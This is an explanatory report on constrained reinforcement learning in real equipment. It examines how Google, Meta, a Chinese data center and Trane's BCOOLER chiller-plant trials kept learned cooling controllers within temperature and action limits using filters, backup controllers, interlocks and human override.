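# Constrained reinforcement learning in real-world control systems

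## What does it mean to constrain a learned controller on real equipment?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller, by trial and error or from logged data, to maximize a numerical reward over time. Much RL research uses games and simulations, but over the past decade engineers have also connected learned controllers to cooling plants, buildings, chemical units, high-altitude balloons, robots and a few road vehicles. Such equipment has to operate within limits. For example, water in a pipe must stay below some temperature, and a robot arm must not press too hard on what it touches. Constrained RL maximizes the reward while keeping specified quantities, such as temperature or force, within limits.

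### A chiller plant as the running example

A chiller plant makes the cold water that air-conditions a large building. The water returns warm from the building, chillers (in effect, very large refrigerators) remove its heat, and cooling towers outside release that heat by evaporation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane used a learned controller to run two such plants. Most of the vocabulary in this section comes from their set-up.

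The *state* is what the controller observes, here 50 numbers that include temperatures, flow rates and whether a given machine is on. The engineers selected them from 176 available, and they are refreshed every five minutes. The *action* is a list of 12 commands, including the number of cooling towers to run and a temperature setpoint for each chiller (between 40 and 52°F). A setpoint is a target value that a lower-level controller then tries to reach. The *reward* for each five-minute step is the negative of the plant's energy use, so using less energy gives a higher reward. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training is the search for a policy that collects more reward over time. Reward over time matters because an action can affect later steps. Switching off a chiller saves power now, but a chiller in these plants may not start and stop more than once in two hours,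 so switching it off at the wrong time can leave the building short of cooling for some time.

A plant like this already has controllers, and RL rarely replaces all of them. The most common type is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which holds one measurement at its setpoint by adjusting something such as a valve. It calculates the adjustment from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that PID dominates the lowest layer of process control and that its weakness is tuning, which gets difficult when a process is complex or changes over time.

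Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model of the process. At each step it computes the best short sequence of actions under that model, with the limits written into the optimization. It carries out the beginning of the sequence, then solves the problem again with new measurements. MPC handles limits more directly than standard RL does, but somebody has to build and maintain the model. Luo and colleagues cite avoiding that work for each building as one reason for choosing RL.

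Supervisory control chooses setpoints and leaves conventional controllers to track them in fast loops. The chiller-plant policy was supervisory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the policy recommended setpoints and did not replace any of the controllers below it.

### The constrained problem

Luo and colleagues write the plant's problem in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x \le a_t \le y\ \ \text{for every } t,\qquad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

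The policy is π, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen while that policy runs, such as changes in the weather. The reward at step t is r_t, and T is the last step that counts. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The engineers set γ to 1 and looked 15 minutes ahead, partly because facility managers find a fixed horizon easier to understand than discounting. The action is a_t, and x and y are its lowest and highest permitted values. The state is s_t, and u is the highest permitted value of c_s, a function of the coming readings, such as the maximum of one temperature sensor up to the horizon T_c.

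The inequality on a_t is an *action constraint*, a limit on the command itself. Software can always enforce a limit such as "set chiller 1 no higher than 42°F" with one comparison before it sends the command. The inequality on c_s is an *observation constraint*, a limit on a later measurement. For example, whether a water temperature stays below 45°F for the next 15 minutes depends on the command, the weather and how much heat the building is producing. The controller can respect such a limit only by predicting the effect of its commands, and a wrong prediction can make it violate the limit. Luo and colleagues concluded that they could not guarantee their observation constraints, so they settled for a controller that would satisfy those constraints whenever its prediction model was right.

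### On average, or at every step

Much of the academic work on constrained RL promises something weaker than a plant engineer would assume from the word "limit". The standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process, attaches a safety cost c to each step and requires only that the expected total stay under a threshold ξ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le \xi$$

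Suppose the cost is 1 for every five-minute step in which the water is too warm, there is no discounting, and the threshold is three such steps a day. A policy that never lets the water get too warm on nine days out of ten, but does so for 30 steps (two and a half hours) on the tenth, averages three steps a day and so satisfies the constraint.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and the imaginary policy fares differently under the others. A *joint chance constraint* caps the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode. If an episode is one day, the policy passes with a 10% cap and fails with a 5% cap. The policy also fails a constraint that must hold at every step with probability 1.

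An average constraint can be used to enforce a chance constraint, because the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violating steps. An engineer who accepts violations on 10% of days can therefore train the policy to average at most 0.1 violating steps a day. This limit can be stricter than necessary. It would reject the imaginary policy, which meets the 10% cap exactly but averages 3 violating steps a day, thirty times the limit.

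Bloor and colleagues say that process plants typically need limits that hold at every step, both during learning and after deployment, whereas standard methods mostly enforce limits only on average, and only for a policy that has finished training. According to *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), strictly meeting limits at every step is impractical in a random environment, because the cost at each step is itself random and may have no upper bound. Both points seem right, and they partly explain why so much of the protection on real equipment sits outside the learning algorithm.

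### Six places to enforce a limit

The earliest place to impose a constraint is the reward. The engineer subtracts a penalty whenever a measurement exceeds its limit, in proportion to the excess. The policy will still exceed the limit if doing so saves enough energy to outweigh the penalty. Bloor and colleagues warn that good penalty coefficients are difficult to find and that even good ones do not guarantee strict compliance. On the chiller plants, Luo and colleagues had trouble even arriving at specific numbers.

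*Constrained training* keeps the limit separate from the reward and has the algorithm find how heavily to penalize violations. The usual method subtracts from the expected reward a term λ(J_C − κ), where J_C is the expected total safety cost, κ is its threshold and λ is a multiplier. The algorithm improves the policy at the current λ, raises λ if the cost is still above the threshold, and repeats. If training converges, the resulting policy meets the limit on average, though individual violations remain possible. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that such methods generally guarantee nothing during training. With high probability, their own algorithm keeps the violation during training below a bound. This bound is the bias in the algorithm's estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of trial runs per update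 grows. They trained policies this way for a humanoid robot and a small drone and transferred them from simulation to hardware without retraining, but they acknowledge that the implementation did not meet some of the assumptions in their theory.

A controller can also enforce constraints each time it selects an action. The chiller-plant controller did this by generating many candidate actions, removing those that broke an action constraint or that a model predicted would break an observation constraint, and choosing the best of the rest. This method guarantees that action constraints are met, but observation constraints are met only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate. Sometimes no candidate remains, so a fallback must be ready to run the plant.

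A *safety layer*, often called a "safety filter" in the research literature, is software between the policy and the equipment that blocks or alters commands it predicts will break a limit. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes its typical parts, which include a monitor that computes a safety margin for the current state and intended action, and a fallback policy that supplies a safe action when the margin is too small. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) proposed a version that changes an unsafe command as little as necessary, whether the command comes from a learned policy or a human driver. This is attractive because engineers can use the layer with a policy they have no reason to trust.

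According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, the layer's guarantee depends on up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the equipment can carry out, and a fallback for when the layer's optimization fails. The guarantee weakens further if the layer is itself a learned model. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) bound how often their filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong in the long run. They describe this as a soft guarantee, and they tested the filter only in simulation.

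The layer can also help or hinder the policy's learning. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), the agent steering a simulated spaceship gradually learned the layer's manoeuvres for avoiding walls, and the layer corrected it less often. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may instead come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it, which is a problem only if someone removes the filter.

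A *backup controller* takes over from the policy instead of correcting its actions as a safety layer does. The chiller plants used their old rule-based program as the backup; other systems may use PID or MPC. The backup provides the performance of a controller the operators already trust, provided that the switch happens while the equipment is in a state from which the backup can recover. Some schemes therefore switch before a violation occurs. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reviews several methods, including model predictive shielding, which switches to the backup whenever it cannot certify that the system could recover after the learned action.

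The constraint closest to the machinery is the *interlock*, a protective function that shuts down or isolates equipment whatever the controller commands. For example, freeze protection on a chiller stops the compressor before the water turns to ice. Interlocks are valuable because they work independently of the controller. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software framework for robots, applies a similar principle by placing limits close to the actuator, where they stay active even if the upstream software or the communication link fails. But an interlock protects only against the hazards its designers foresaw, and it does so by stopping the machine, which in the chiller's case also stops the cooling.

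In this report, "constrained RL" covers both constrained training and safety-layered RL, in which the policy may have learned nothing about the limits. A strict definition would include only constrained training, and Mestres and colleagues correctly observe that safety filters do not directly address the problem of optimizing a policy subject to constraints. This report uses the wider definition because many deployed systems enforce their limits outside the learning algorithm. When an operator of such a system reports no violations, the filter, backup or interlock may be responsible, and the same policy might have broken a limit every day without them.

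### From simulator to standing operation

A clean safety record also means little unless we know how much of the equipment's operating time the controller was in charge. Deployments usually pass through five stages, though some skip one, and each case in the later sections is labeled with its stage.

In a *simulator*, a controller can violate constraints without real-world consequences. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulator built on a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Its cooling-tower agent reads power use, water temperatures and outdoor conditions, then adjusts the temperature setpoints. Its reward is the negative of the power consumed. Results from the simulator are only as good as the model.

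*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a final check at the end of this stage. The procedure tests a finished policy under a mix of normal and stressful conditions specified in advance, then returns one of three verdicts: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain and stay with PID or MPC. Of the policies it cleared, 4.4% were unsafe, against 8.6% for the best competing method. These results come from simulations of a papermaking line and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, and the procedure's guarantee covers only the specified mix of conditions.

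In *shadow mode* the policy receives live measurements and computes commands, but the software only logs them. Operators can spot strange commands and count breaches of action constraints, but they cannot see what the commands would have done, because the equipment never follows them. Statistical estimates of these effects from old logs are of limited help. Bloor and colleagues explain that the basic method for judging a new policy from such logs weights each recorded run by how likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions. Most industrial controllers are deterministic, so the weight falls to zero wherever the new policy would have acted differently, and the logs provide no evidence about the commands it would have given instead.

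In the *advice to operators* stage, people read the recommendations and decide whether to carry them out. Google's data centers began using an AI system this way for cooling in 2016. Gamble and Gao (2018) later announced a move to direct control in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

In a *supervised trial*, the policy commands the equipment for a limited time while staff watch and can withdraw it. The chiller-plant experiments were supervised trials that ran for three months at each site, with the learned controller and the old rules alternating daily. The controller's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch to accept them, and either the developers or Trane could end AI control at any time.

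*Standing operation* means that the learned controller is the normal way of running the equipment, with no end date. It brings problems that a trial may be too short to reveal. Luo and colleagues note that scale and biofilm build up on a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years and slowly reduce its efficiency, which jumps back when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift in the same way until a technician recalibrates them. The policy then has to run a plant whose condition has changed since the policy was trained.

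## How was AI control of data center cooling kept within limits?

In about two years, Google's AI for data center cooling went from advising operators to routinely controlling the cooling itself. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that cooling accounts for 30 to 40% of the energy used in a typical large data center. They say most sites still rely on PID controllers that engineers tune by hand and run conservatively to prevent overheating. A learned controller saves energy partly by being less cautious, so a separate safeguard has to keep the servers from overheating.

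### From recommendations to direct control

Evans and Gao (2016) announced the first system in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. They used years of sensor logs (temperatures, power, pump speeds, setpoints) to train a group of neural networks to predict future power usage effectiveness (quoted in InfoQ, 2016), which is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computers, so 1.0 would be perfect. Networks also forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, according to Silicon UK's *Google Uses DeepMind AI To Slash Data Centre Energy Use*. Engineers would need these forecasts to judge whether a recommendation might break a limit.

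The World Economic Forum's *Google harnesses the power of AI to cut energy use* (2016) reports Google's claim that it cut cooling energy by "as much as 40%", which is a maximum, not an average.

Operators carried out the recommendations themselves. Gamble and Gao report that the operators learned some new practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed while using a quarter of the power. But by Google's account, following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. The resulting system controls the cooling directly, issuing commands every five minutes.

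### The five-minute cycle and its eight safeguards

In each cycle, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of commands would affect energy efficiency and temperature. Among the combinations that satisfy the safety constraints, the software picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data center. The local control system there checks the commands again before carrying them out.

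Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. They explain some at length and others in a single line, so the account below of what each one guards against is partly inference.

*Uncertainty estimation* guards against bad predictions. The system chooses among billions of possible actions, and its networks will greatly underestimate the energy use of some, usually those unlike anything in the training data. A search for the lowest predicted energy use tends to select these actions. The system therefore estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence.

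*Two-layer verification* catches out-of-bounds commands. The cloud software checks its chosen actions against a list of constraints that the operators wrote, and the local control system then applies its own list. The second check still works if the cloud software has a bug. Neither check protects against a hazard missing from both lists.

*Constant communication* between the cloud and the plant presumably guards against a lost connection, which could leave the equipment running on old setpoints as the weather and server load change.

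A command can pass every check and still break an observation constraint. *Continuous monitoring* detects violations of the safety constraints, and *automatic failover* then moves the system to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. *Smooth transfer* keeps the switch itself from causing sudden changes. The site's old *rules and heuristics* serve as the backup controller. *Human override* lets operators leave AI control at any time. It is the only one of the eight mechanisms that could deal with a problem nobody had anticipated, if somebody sees it in time.

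The automatic failover happens only after a violation. That is acceptable if the operators set the software's limits well inside what the equipment can tolerate, but Gamble and Gao do not give the margin. They say they deliberately confined the system to a narrower operating range, accepted smaller savings in return, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This restriction may have contributed as much to safety as any of the eight mechanisms, because it probably kept the plant near conditions for which the networks had plenty of data and the operators knew the old rules worked.

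### What Google gained

Cooling engineers measure efficiency in kilowatts per ton, the power needed to provide one ton of cooling (about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal). Direct AI control improved on the historical figure by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later. With a 30% improvement, a plant that once needed 0.60 kilowatts per ton would need about 0.42.

Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to training data, which rose from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period. Weather could also have contributed. Their chart runs from September 2017 to July 2018, and cold outside air reduces the energy needed for cooling. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, praised the system for learning to use winter conditions to make colder water than usual. The chart plots a trailing twelve-month figure, which would even out the seasons after a full year of direct control,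 but the system had not yet run that long, and the post describes no correction for weather.

All of this comes from a company blog post. It gives no count of violations, failovers or overrides, so readers can't tell whether the system fell back on the old rules once a year or every week.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning" (RL). *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), by Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google, describes DeepMind's earlier work as a predictive model of power usage effectiveness. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Pranjal Rawat declines to count Google's data centers as a confirmed use of RL unless a public primary source shows that the controller used RL and not predictive control. But he also writes that the Trane chiller-plant trials, which he does count, build on "earlier reinforcement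 learning" for Google's data centers.

The Trane controller and Google's 2018 controller both filter many candidate commands through a set of constraints and take their networks' uncertainty into account. The Trane controller also took occasional exploratory actions to improve its model, and its developers published what its networks learned to predict. Google has given less detail about its 2018 system, so outsiders can't tell how similar the two controllers are.

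The 2018 system probably counts as RL under a broad definition, because it learned from a growing log of plant data and chose commands to reduce future energy use. Calling the 2016 system RL is harder to justify, since it made forecasts for people to act on. The label doesn't affect how Google enforced its limits, but it matters for RL's track record, because Google's data centers are among the few places where a learned controller of this kind has become the normal way to run the equipment.

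### Three hours of careful experiment

Lazic and colleagues call their controller model-based RL, although it is also a model predictive control (MPC) controller. It managed cooling on a Google server floor, where dozens of air handling units blow chilled air toward the servers. The controller adjusted each unit's fan speed and water valve. Its model initially predicted no change regardless of the commands, and the system learned by experimenting on the live floor for three hours.

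The experiments followed a simple rule:

$$u_i[t+1]=\max\bigl(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_i[t]+v_i)\bigr),\qquad v_i\sim\text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta)$$

Here u_i[t] is the fan speed or valve opening of unit i at time t, and v_i is a random step no larger than Δ. The software adds the step and clips the result to the permitted range. Lazic and colleagues took the range from past operation, and they limited the steps because large jumps can wear out the hardware.

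Both limits are action constraints, so the software could guarantee them. The rule does not include temperature, so during the three hours the servers' safety depended on the assumption that commands within the historical range would not overheat them. That assumption could fail if every fan was at its minimum at once, but this was very unlikely because dozens of units were taking independent random steps.

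The data went into a linear model of how temperature and air pressure respond to the fans and valves nearby. Every 30 seconds, the controller then looked for the sequence of commands that minimized a cost of this form, added up over the units and the coming time steps:

$$\sum_s q_s\,(x_s-x_s^{\text{target}})^2+\sum_c r_c\,(u_c-u_c^{\min})^2$$

The first sum penalizes deviations of temperatures and pressures (x_s) from their targets, and the second penalizes using more fan power or water than the minimum. The weights q_s and r_c set the balance between the two. The limits on the commands stayed strict in this phase too, but temperature had only a target. The servers were protected by the margin between that target and the temperature that would harm them, and by new measurements every 30 seconds, which corrected the model's errors.

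Lazic and colleagues also tested whether they needed to experiment with random steps. They trained a second model on a week of logs from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data as the first model had. Control with the second model cost 7% more under comparable conditions, because the PID controllers had kept the floor so steady that the logs contained little information about the effects of changing the commands. They trained a third model on three hours in which the controller always took the action that looked best at the time. Control with that model cost 27% more than with the model trained on random steps.

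The new system reduced the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9% compared with the PID controllers, although the PID controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. The comparison used roughly a day of data from the new system and a week from the PID controllers. It included only readings close to the targets, which were about three quarters of the total in the most direct comparison. Excluding the other readings is sensible for comparing costs, but those readings matter most for safety. Lazic and colleagues show that conditions stayed near their targets most of the time, but they do not report how often, if ever, a temperature exceeded its upper bound.

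### Training in a simulator

Meta trained its policy in simulation because learning on live equipment risked overheating. Most of its data centers cool their servers with outside air, adding water when the air is too hot or too dry. The building management system has to keep the air between 65 and 85°F and between 13 and 80% relative humidity. The learned policy sets only the target for how much air the supply fans deliver, and the temperature and humidity limits stay fixed.

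The simulator models the building's physics, including its geometry, materials and cooling equipment. The training process starts from a real historical observation, tests various airflow targets in the simulator and records the predicted conditions and reward for each. The best pairs of observation and action become new training data for the policy. Engineers can also simulate conditions that have never occurred at the site, such as extreme weather. Once the policy controls the real fans, safety depends on how closely the simulator matches the building.

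In 2021, Meta began a pilot in one data center region, with the policy directly controlling the airflow target. Over the next couple of years, the pilot cut supply fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Meta reported in 2024 that temperatures "never went out of spec", but the only evidence it gave was one temperature chart, and it did not mention a backup controller. By then, Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centers.

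Zhan and colleagues argue that good simulators of server rooms are exceptionally hard to build and that policies trained in them can hardly be deployed in real data centers. Meta's pilot is a fair counterexample, but its task was easier because its policy chose only one airflow target, while Zhan's policy had to coordinate up to 11 cooling units with two controls each.

### Learning from old logs

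Zhan and colleagues used offline RL, which learns a policy from recorded data without experimenting on the equipment. They had 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms in a commercial data center in China that serves a large video-sharing website. The limits entered through the reward:

$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n\ln\bigl(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\bigr)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m\ln\bigl(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\bigr)$$

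For each cooling unit m, f_m is the fan speed, o_m is the valve opening, and L_m is the temperature of the air leaving the unit. T_n is the reading of temperature sensor n in a cold aisle, where the servers draw in air. The thresholds are ρ_T and ρ_L, the β terms are weights, and r_0 is a constant that keeps the reward positive.

The logarithms make the penalty begin before a limit is reached. With temperatures in degrees Celsius, a sensor three degrees below the threshold adds about 0.05, one at the threshold adds 0.69, and one three degrees above adds 3.05 (each multiplied by its weight). The policy can still exceed a limit, but it is penalized for doing so. On a small test rig, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the weight on cold-aisle temperature by five and by ten. No version of the policy broke the limit in its six-hour runs, and energy use barely changed, so the penalty was not hard to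 set, at least on that rig.

Two further terms in the training kept the policy from relying too heavily on its own predictions. One penalized commands that differed from those in the logs. For the other, which came from physics, Zhan and colleagues trained one model to predict how the room changes after a command and another to run the change backward, then penalized commands for which the two disagreed. Disagreement suggests that the models are unreliable in that situation. This was their answer to the narrow range of conditions in PID logs, a problem that Lazic and colleagues had found. Zhan and colleagues also had far more than a week of logs.

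A policy learned from logs can still be unsafe. The test rig had 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C. On it, two competing learned controllers, one of them an offline RL method, used less energy but let the cold aisle get too warm.

In the commercial data center, the team first inspected the policy's commands without carrying them out. The operator then let the policy control four units in each room, with PID controlling the others. The policy later controlled six, and finally all of them. The software averaged each command with the previous four, which prevented abrupt changes, and wrote the result directly to the cooling units. During 2024 the system ran for more than 2,000 hours, and Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the 25°C limit in the cold aisles.

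Much of the evidence comes from tests in which the policy controlled only some of the units. In the two-week test it ran four, and PID controllers on the rest could make up for some of its mistakes, so a clean record there is weaker evidence of what the policy would do alone. In the main comparison the policy ran every unit, but for only 24 hours in one room and about 55 hours in the other.

The savings of 14 to 21% also rest on little baseline data. The highest figures for each room, 21% and 20%, come from comparing one to three days in autumn with PID readings from a single day in May. Zhan and colleagues also checked the hours just before and after the policy took over in autumn, and efficiency improved markedly then too. But the percentages cover only the cooling units in the server rooms, which used about 25 kilowatts in one room and 37 in the other. The policy saved between 3 and 8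 kilowatts per room, while the servers drew 550 to 620.

Percentages from different systems are hard to compare because they measure different things. Google's 30% is energy per unit of cooling, Meta's 20% is supply fan energy, and the 9% that Lazic and colleagues report is the combined cost of power and water on the server floor. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, cite a review in which savings from machine learning range from 2 to 89%, too wide a spread to rank the methods. Live tests are also uncommon. Of the 28 control studies they classified, 18 used only simulation and 5 reached physical hardware or a working facility. These counts are rough because one person classified the studies from their abstracts.

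## How were a building operator's rules turned into constraints?

Google's data center operators wrote lists of limits for their system, but Gamble and Gao do not reproduce them. The two chiller-plant trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane are much better documented. The controller, which Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER, is a constrained learner that uses an ensemble of neural networks. They spend much of their paper on what went wrong. They say its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centers. The new sites were harder to control because each plant had several chillers to coordinate, and because demand for cooling in a commercial building rises and falls with the number of people inside.

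### Twelve controls and 83 limits

The chillers pass the building's heat from the chilled water to a second loop, the condenser water, which releases it in the cooling towers. At one site, BCOOLER had 12 controls over the two loops. Five were temperature setpoints: one for each of three chillers, one for the cooling towers, and one for "free cooling", in which cold weather chills the water without the chillers' compressors. Five more set how many machines to run, such as one to three condenser-water pumps. The other two set the flow of condenser water and the pressure difference that pushes chilled water through the building.

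The team wrote rules by hand to set the number of chillers, because BCOOLER's neural networks looked only 15 minutes ahead and stopping a chiller could constrain the plant for two hours. They also considered letting BCOOLER choose the order in which chillers start, but dropped the idea because that order can change only every few weeks.

The team used 59 action constraints, which had to hold without exception, and 24 observation constraints, for which it tolerated a small amount of violation. No such list existed before the project. Facility managers could tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but they had never had to write down in advance, as inequalities, everything that would count as wrong.

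The old controller is a rule-based program, known in the industry as a sequence of operations, that specifies what to do in each situation. Most bad combinations of settings never occur under it, so nobody needs to write rules against them. A search through thousands of combinations will include the bad ones, so it needs explicit constraints to exclude them.

Some rules were complicated even after the managers had stated them. One had this form:

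$$t_1\le\min\Bigl(h_3,\ 3+\max\bigl(h_1,\ \min\bigl(l_1,\ l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\bigr)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here t₁ is a measured temperature. The other symbols include both measurements and values the facility manager chose, but Luo and colleagues do not say which is which. The rule looks like a sliding limit. As o₁ rises from l₂ to h₂, the innermost expression moves in a straight line from l₁ to h₁, and the functions around it keep it within that range. The rule then adds 3 degrees and caps the result at h₃.

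Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature and the line runs from 48°F on a 50°F day to 42°F on an 80°F day. On a 65°F day the line gives 45°F, so the water may be as warm as 48°F unless h₃ is lower. A manager would probably have said that the water can be a bit warmer when it's cool outside.

### Choosing a command every five minutes

BCOOLER had about one minute of each five-minute step to choose a command. Even with only four values for each continuous control, its 12 controls allowed around 10 million combinations, so it first built candidate commands one control at a time, dropping any value that broke an action constraint before moving to the next control. It sampled most values close to the current setting and a few further away. It kept about 100,000 permitted commands and discarded any excess at random.

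Ten neural networks then evaluated each candidate. They had the same design, but each started from different random weights and was trained on the data in a different order. Each network used 50 readings and 12 commands to predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest values that the constrained measurements would reach in that time (24 values in all). The team retrained the networks every day on what had happened in the plant.

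The average of the ten predictions, μ, served as the forecast, and their standard deviation, σ, as the measure of uncertainty. Networks tend to agree about commands that resemble their training data and to disagree about unusual ones. BCOOLER kept a command only if every constrained measurement passed this test:

$$\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c\le u$$

The limit is u, and α is the weight on uncertainty, which the team set to 1. For a lower limit, the test runs in the opposite direction. From the remaining commands, BCOOLER normally picked the one with the lowest μ_E + ασ_E, the predicted power plus its uncertainty.

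Here is an invented example with three commands, a limit of 45°F and an α of 1:

| Command | Predicted temperature | Temperature plus uncertainty | Predicted power | Power plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.5°F | 44.7°F | 410 ± 10 kW | 420 kW |
| B | 44.8 ± 0.4°F | 45.2°F | 380 ± 5 kW | 385 kW |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.6°F | 44.6°F | 400 ± 30 kW | 430 kW |

B has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is below the limit, but the software discards it because its temperature plus uncertainty is above the limit. C has a lower predicted power than A, but the networks' predictions for C vary much more. With that uncertainty included, BCOOLER sends A because its score of 420 is lower than C's 430.

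BCOOLER explored in 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day. In those steps, uncertainty counted in a command's favor, so A would score 410 − 10 = 400 kW and C would score 400 − 30 = 370 kW. The software then picked a command at random, with better odds for lower scores. With the team's setting for those odds, and scores in kilowatts, C would have a 57% chance and A a 43% chance. B would still have no chance, because the filter also applied during exploration. Exploration improves the model, but building operators don't necessarily welcome it. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, report that developers have to negotiate the exploration schedule with each facility, which often wants to move from experiments to savings sooner.

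An α of 1 gives only moderate protection. If the networks' disagreement matched their true errors, and those errors followed a bell curve, a command that only just passed the filter would break the limit about one time in six. B would break it nearly one time in three. A larger α would be safer but would rule out more of the energy-saving commands. No value of α helps much when all ten networks make the same error, which can happen because they learned from the same logs and sensors.

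The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could alter the command before passing it to the equipment.

### What the trials measured

One trial took place at a university, where the plant cooled several campus buildings. The other was at a commercial building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both trials lasted three months and ran between warm and cool weather.

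Switching daily between BCOOLER and the old rules exposed both to similar weather and demand. The team dropped the first two hours after each handover, when the other controller's decisions might still affect the plant. It grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

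The savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the commercial building, based on the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce them.

This comparison is fairer than most of those behind the data center figures, which rely on historical averages or a few days of baseline data. Engineers had also tuned the old rules while preparing the sites for AI control, so the baseline was decent. Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that the gain over an ordinary plant would probably be larger.

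The savings depended on conditions. BCOOLER did best in cool weather and at low load, when the machines had spare capacity and it had more choice about which to run harder. For example, it often ran the cooling towers harder than the old rules did. This made the condenser water colder, which reduced the work the chillers had to do, and total power use fell. On hot days, with the equipment near its maximum, there was less to gain. Luo and colleagues argue that the trials covered enough kinds of weather to suggest that BCOOLER would work all year. It may, but the savings over a whole year in a hot climate would probably be smaller.

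Savings also grew during the trial. Over the same period, the networks gained more data, the team fixed software faults, and the weather turned cooler. The trial was too short to separate the effects of these changes.

Luo and colleagues report less about constraint violations than about energy use. They write in their main results that BCOOLER kept occupants as comfortable as before by respecting the managers' constraints. Their more detailed account covers only one of the sites, and its results are more mixed. BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints "most of the time", at a rate comparable to that of the old rules, and both controllers broke some limits that the team had made too tight. The text doesn't give percentages or say how far or for how long the readings exceeded the limits. If the team left the two hours after each handover out of this count too, the count may miss some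 of the riskier moments, when a controller takes over a plant in a state that the other controller produced.

The team had written these limits for BCOOLER, and nobody had designed the old rules around them, so the old controller's violations don't show that it was unsafe. Luo and colleagues reasoned that if the old rules often broke a limit and nobody had complained about the building, the limit was probably stricter than necessary, and they adjusted the limits with Trane. These changes make the violation rate hard to interpret, because a reading that counted as a violation early in the trial might have been acceptable later.

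Luo and colleagues presented the work as a spotlight at a workshop of NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. Trane's parent company, Trane Technologies, has since invested in a different method. In January 2025 it completed its purchase of BrainBox AI, which makes autonomous building controls (Trane Technologies, 2025). In August 2026 it announced that its AI lab had developed a form of MPC with a learned model, in which each building can have its own constraints on comfort and on how often equipment switches on and off (Trane Technologies, 2026). The company claims savings of up to 19% in early testing, but it calls the work exploratory, and field trials are still to come.

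### Contradictory limits and missing limits

In some control cycles, the filters ruled out every command. Suppose one rule caps a chiller's setpoint at 42°F and another limits changes to 1°F per step. Each rule is sensible, but if the setpoint is 44°F when the old controller hands over the chiller, no value satisfies both. The real conflicts involved values that the facility managers had picked individually, and the team had to work out with Trane which limits the plant needed.

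A limit can also be too strict without blocking every command. The team found several such limits by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules. In some cases, BCOOLER would have chosen the same action as the old rules if its constraints had allowed it, so the team and Trane relaxed those constraints.

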